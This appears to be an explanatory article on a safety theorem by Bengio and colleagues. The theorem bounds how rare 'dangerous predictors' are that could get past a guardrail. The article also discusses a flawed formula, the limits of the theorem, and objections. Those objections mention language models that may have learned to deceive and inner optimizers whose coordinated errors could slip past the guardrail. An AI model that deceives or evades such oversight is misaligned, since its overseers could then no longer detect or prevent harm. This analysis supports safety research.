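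### How rare are dangerous predictors?

Bengio and colleagues illustrate why $R_{\text{shell}}$ should be small by imagining a chatbot that could seriously harm the mental health of 100 users. For this to happen, the guardrail would have to misjudge perhaps 100 critical messages per user, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, only a fraction $0.01^{10{,}000}=10^{-20{,}000}$ of predictors would make them all.

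The numbers are illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. Independence is a poor assumption here because a neural network's errors often have a common cause. If one in a million networks in some band generally underestimates this kind of harm, and the underestimate is enough to let the harm through, $R_{\text{shell}}$ is at least one in a million.

An appendix makes the geometric argument more precise. Under further assumptions, the dangerous share of band $B$ after training is at most

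$$\exp\!\left[K_B(t)+K_B^{\mu}+\ln N_H(B)-d_B\Psi_B\right].$$

Here $d_B$ is the effective number of dimensions in which predictors in the band can vary, and $\Psi_B$ measures how rare a harmful pattern of errors is per dimension. $N_H(B)$ counts the harmful patterns. $K_B^{\mu}$ allows for an initialization that favors them, and $K_B(t)$ allows for features visible to training, such as gradients, that happen to indicate danger. The appendix proves the inequality from its assumptions, but it argues without proof that the last term outweighs the others.

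In the simplest case, a predictor's errors point in a random direction in $d_B$ dimensions. The predictor is dangerous if the share of its squared error in $m$ critical dimensions exceeds a threshold. The average share is $m/d_B$. The printed formula for the probability of danger reverses the two arguments of a KL divergence and can give too low a value. With $d_B=1{,}000$, $m=2$ and a threshold of ten times the average share, the true probability is $0.98^{499}$, or about 4 in 100,000, but the formula gives less than one in a million.

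With the arguments in the right order, a threshold of $c$ times the average share gives an exponent of about $\frac m2(c-1-\ln c)$ when $m$ is much smaller than $d_B$. For $c=10$, that is 3.3 nats per critical dimension, however large $d_B$ is. Bengio and colleagues expect $K_B(t)$ and $\ln N_H(B)$ to grow at most in proportion to $m$, but in this case those two terms and $K_B^{\mu}$ together must also stay below 3.3 nats per critical dimension. The exponent grows with $d_B$ if a dangerous predictor must put a fixed share of its total error, such as 10%, into the critical dimensions. It is not known whether real dangerous predictors must do so.

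### Limits and replies

Neither $R_{\text{shell}}$ nor $C_{\text{bad}}$ is directly computable in practice. Finding many dangerous predictors in a narrow loss band would refute a claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small, but a failed search would not confirm it. Sampling random networks doesn't help much either, since almost none of them have the low loss of a trained predictor.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio described the guarantee as an "exponentially small probability" of achieving a harmful goal that a randomly initialized network could achieve only by extreme luck. He said the current mathematics requires training from scratch, so fine-tuning an existing language model would lose the guarantee. An existing model may already have learned to deceive, so dangerous predictors may not be rare when fine-tuning begins. Bengio also said that adding noise during training can help secure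 the guarantee, but the paper leaves the effect of noise on $C_{\text{bad}}$ to future research.

One objection is that training could create an inner optimizer, a process inside the network that pursues its own goal. Bengio and colleagues reply that it would need a coordinated pattern of errors to get past the guardrail, so the bound already accounts for it. They are right, but the bound is then small only if such optimizers are rare at initialization and training doesn't favor them. Another objection is that a network may contain knowledge that its answers don't reveal. The design requires the system to explain its predictions through statements that people can inspect. Bengio and colleagues consider this only a partial solution, because some knowledge may be impossible to put into words.

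The theorem does not cover misuse, honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation, or agents built on top of the predictor. It also leaves out adversarial queries and interactions between several predictors.

The paper also gives a simpler result that doesn't use the assumption about $C_{\text{bad}}$ or require dangerous predictors to be rare. If training converges to the exact posterior, and deploying that posterior behind the guardrail is safe enough, then the trained system is safe enough in the limit. But this result gives no guarantee for a predictor whose training stops after a finite time.
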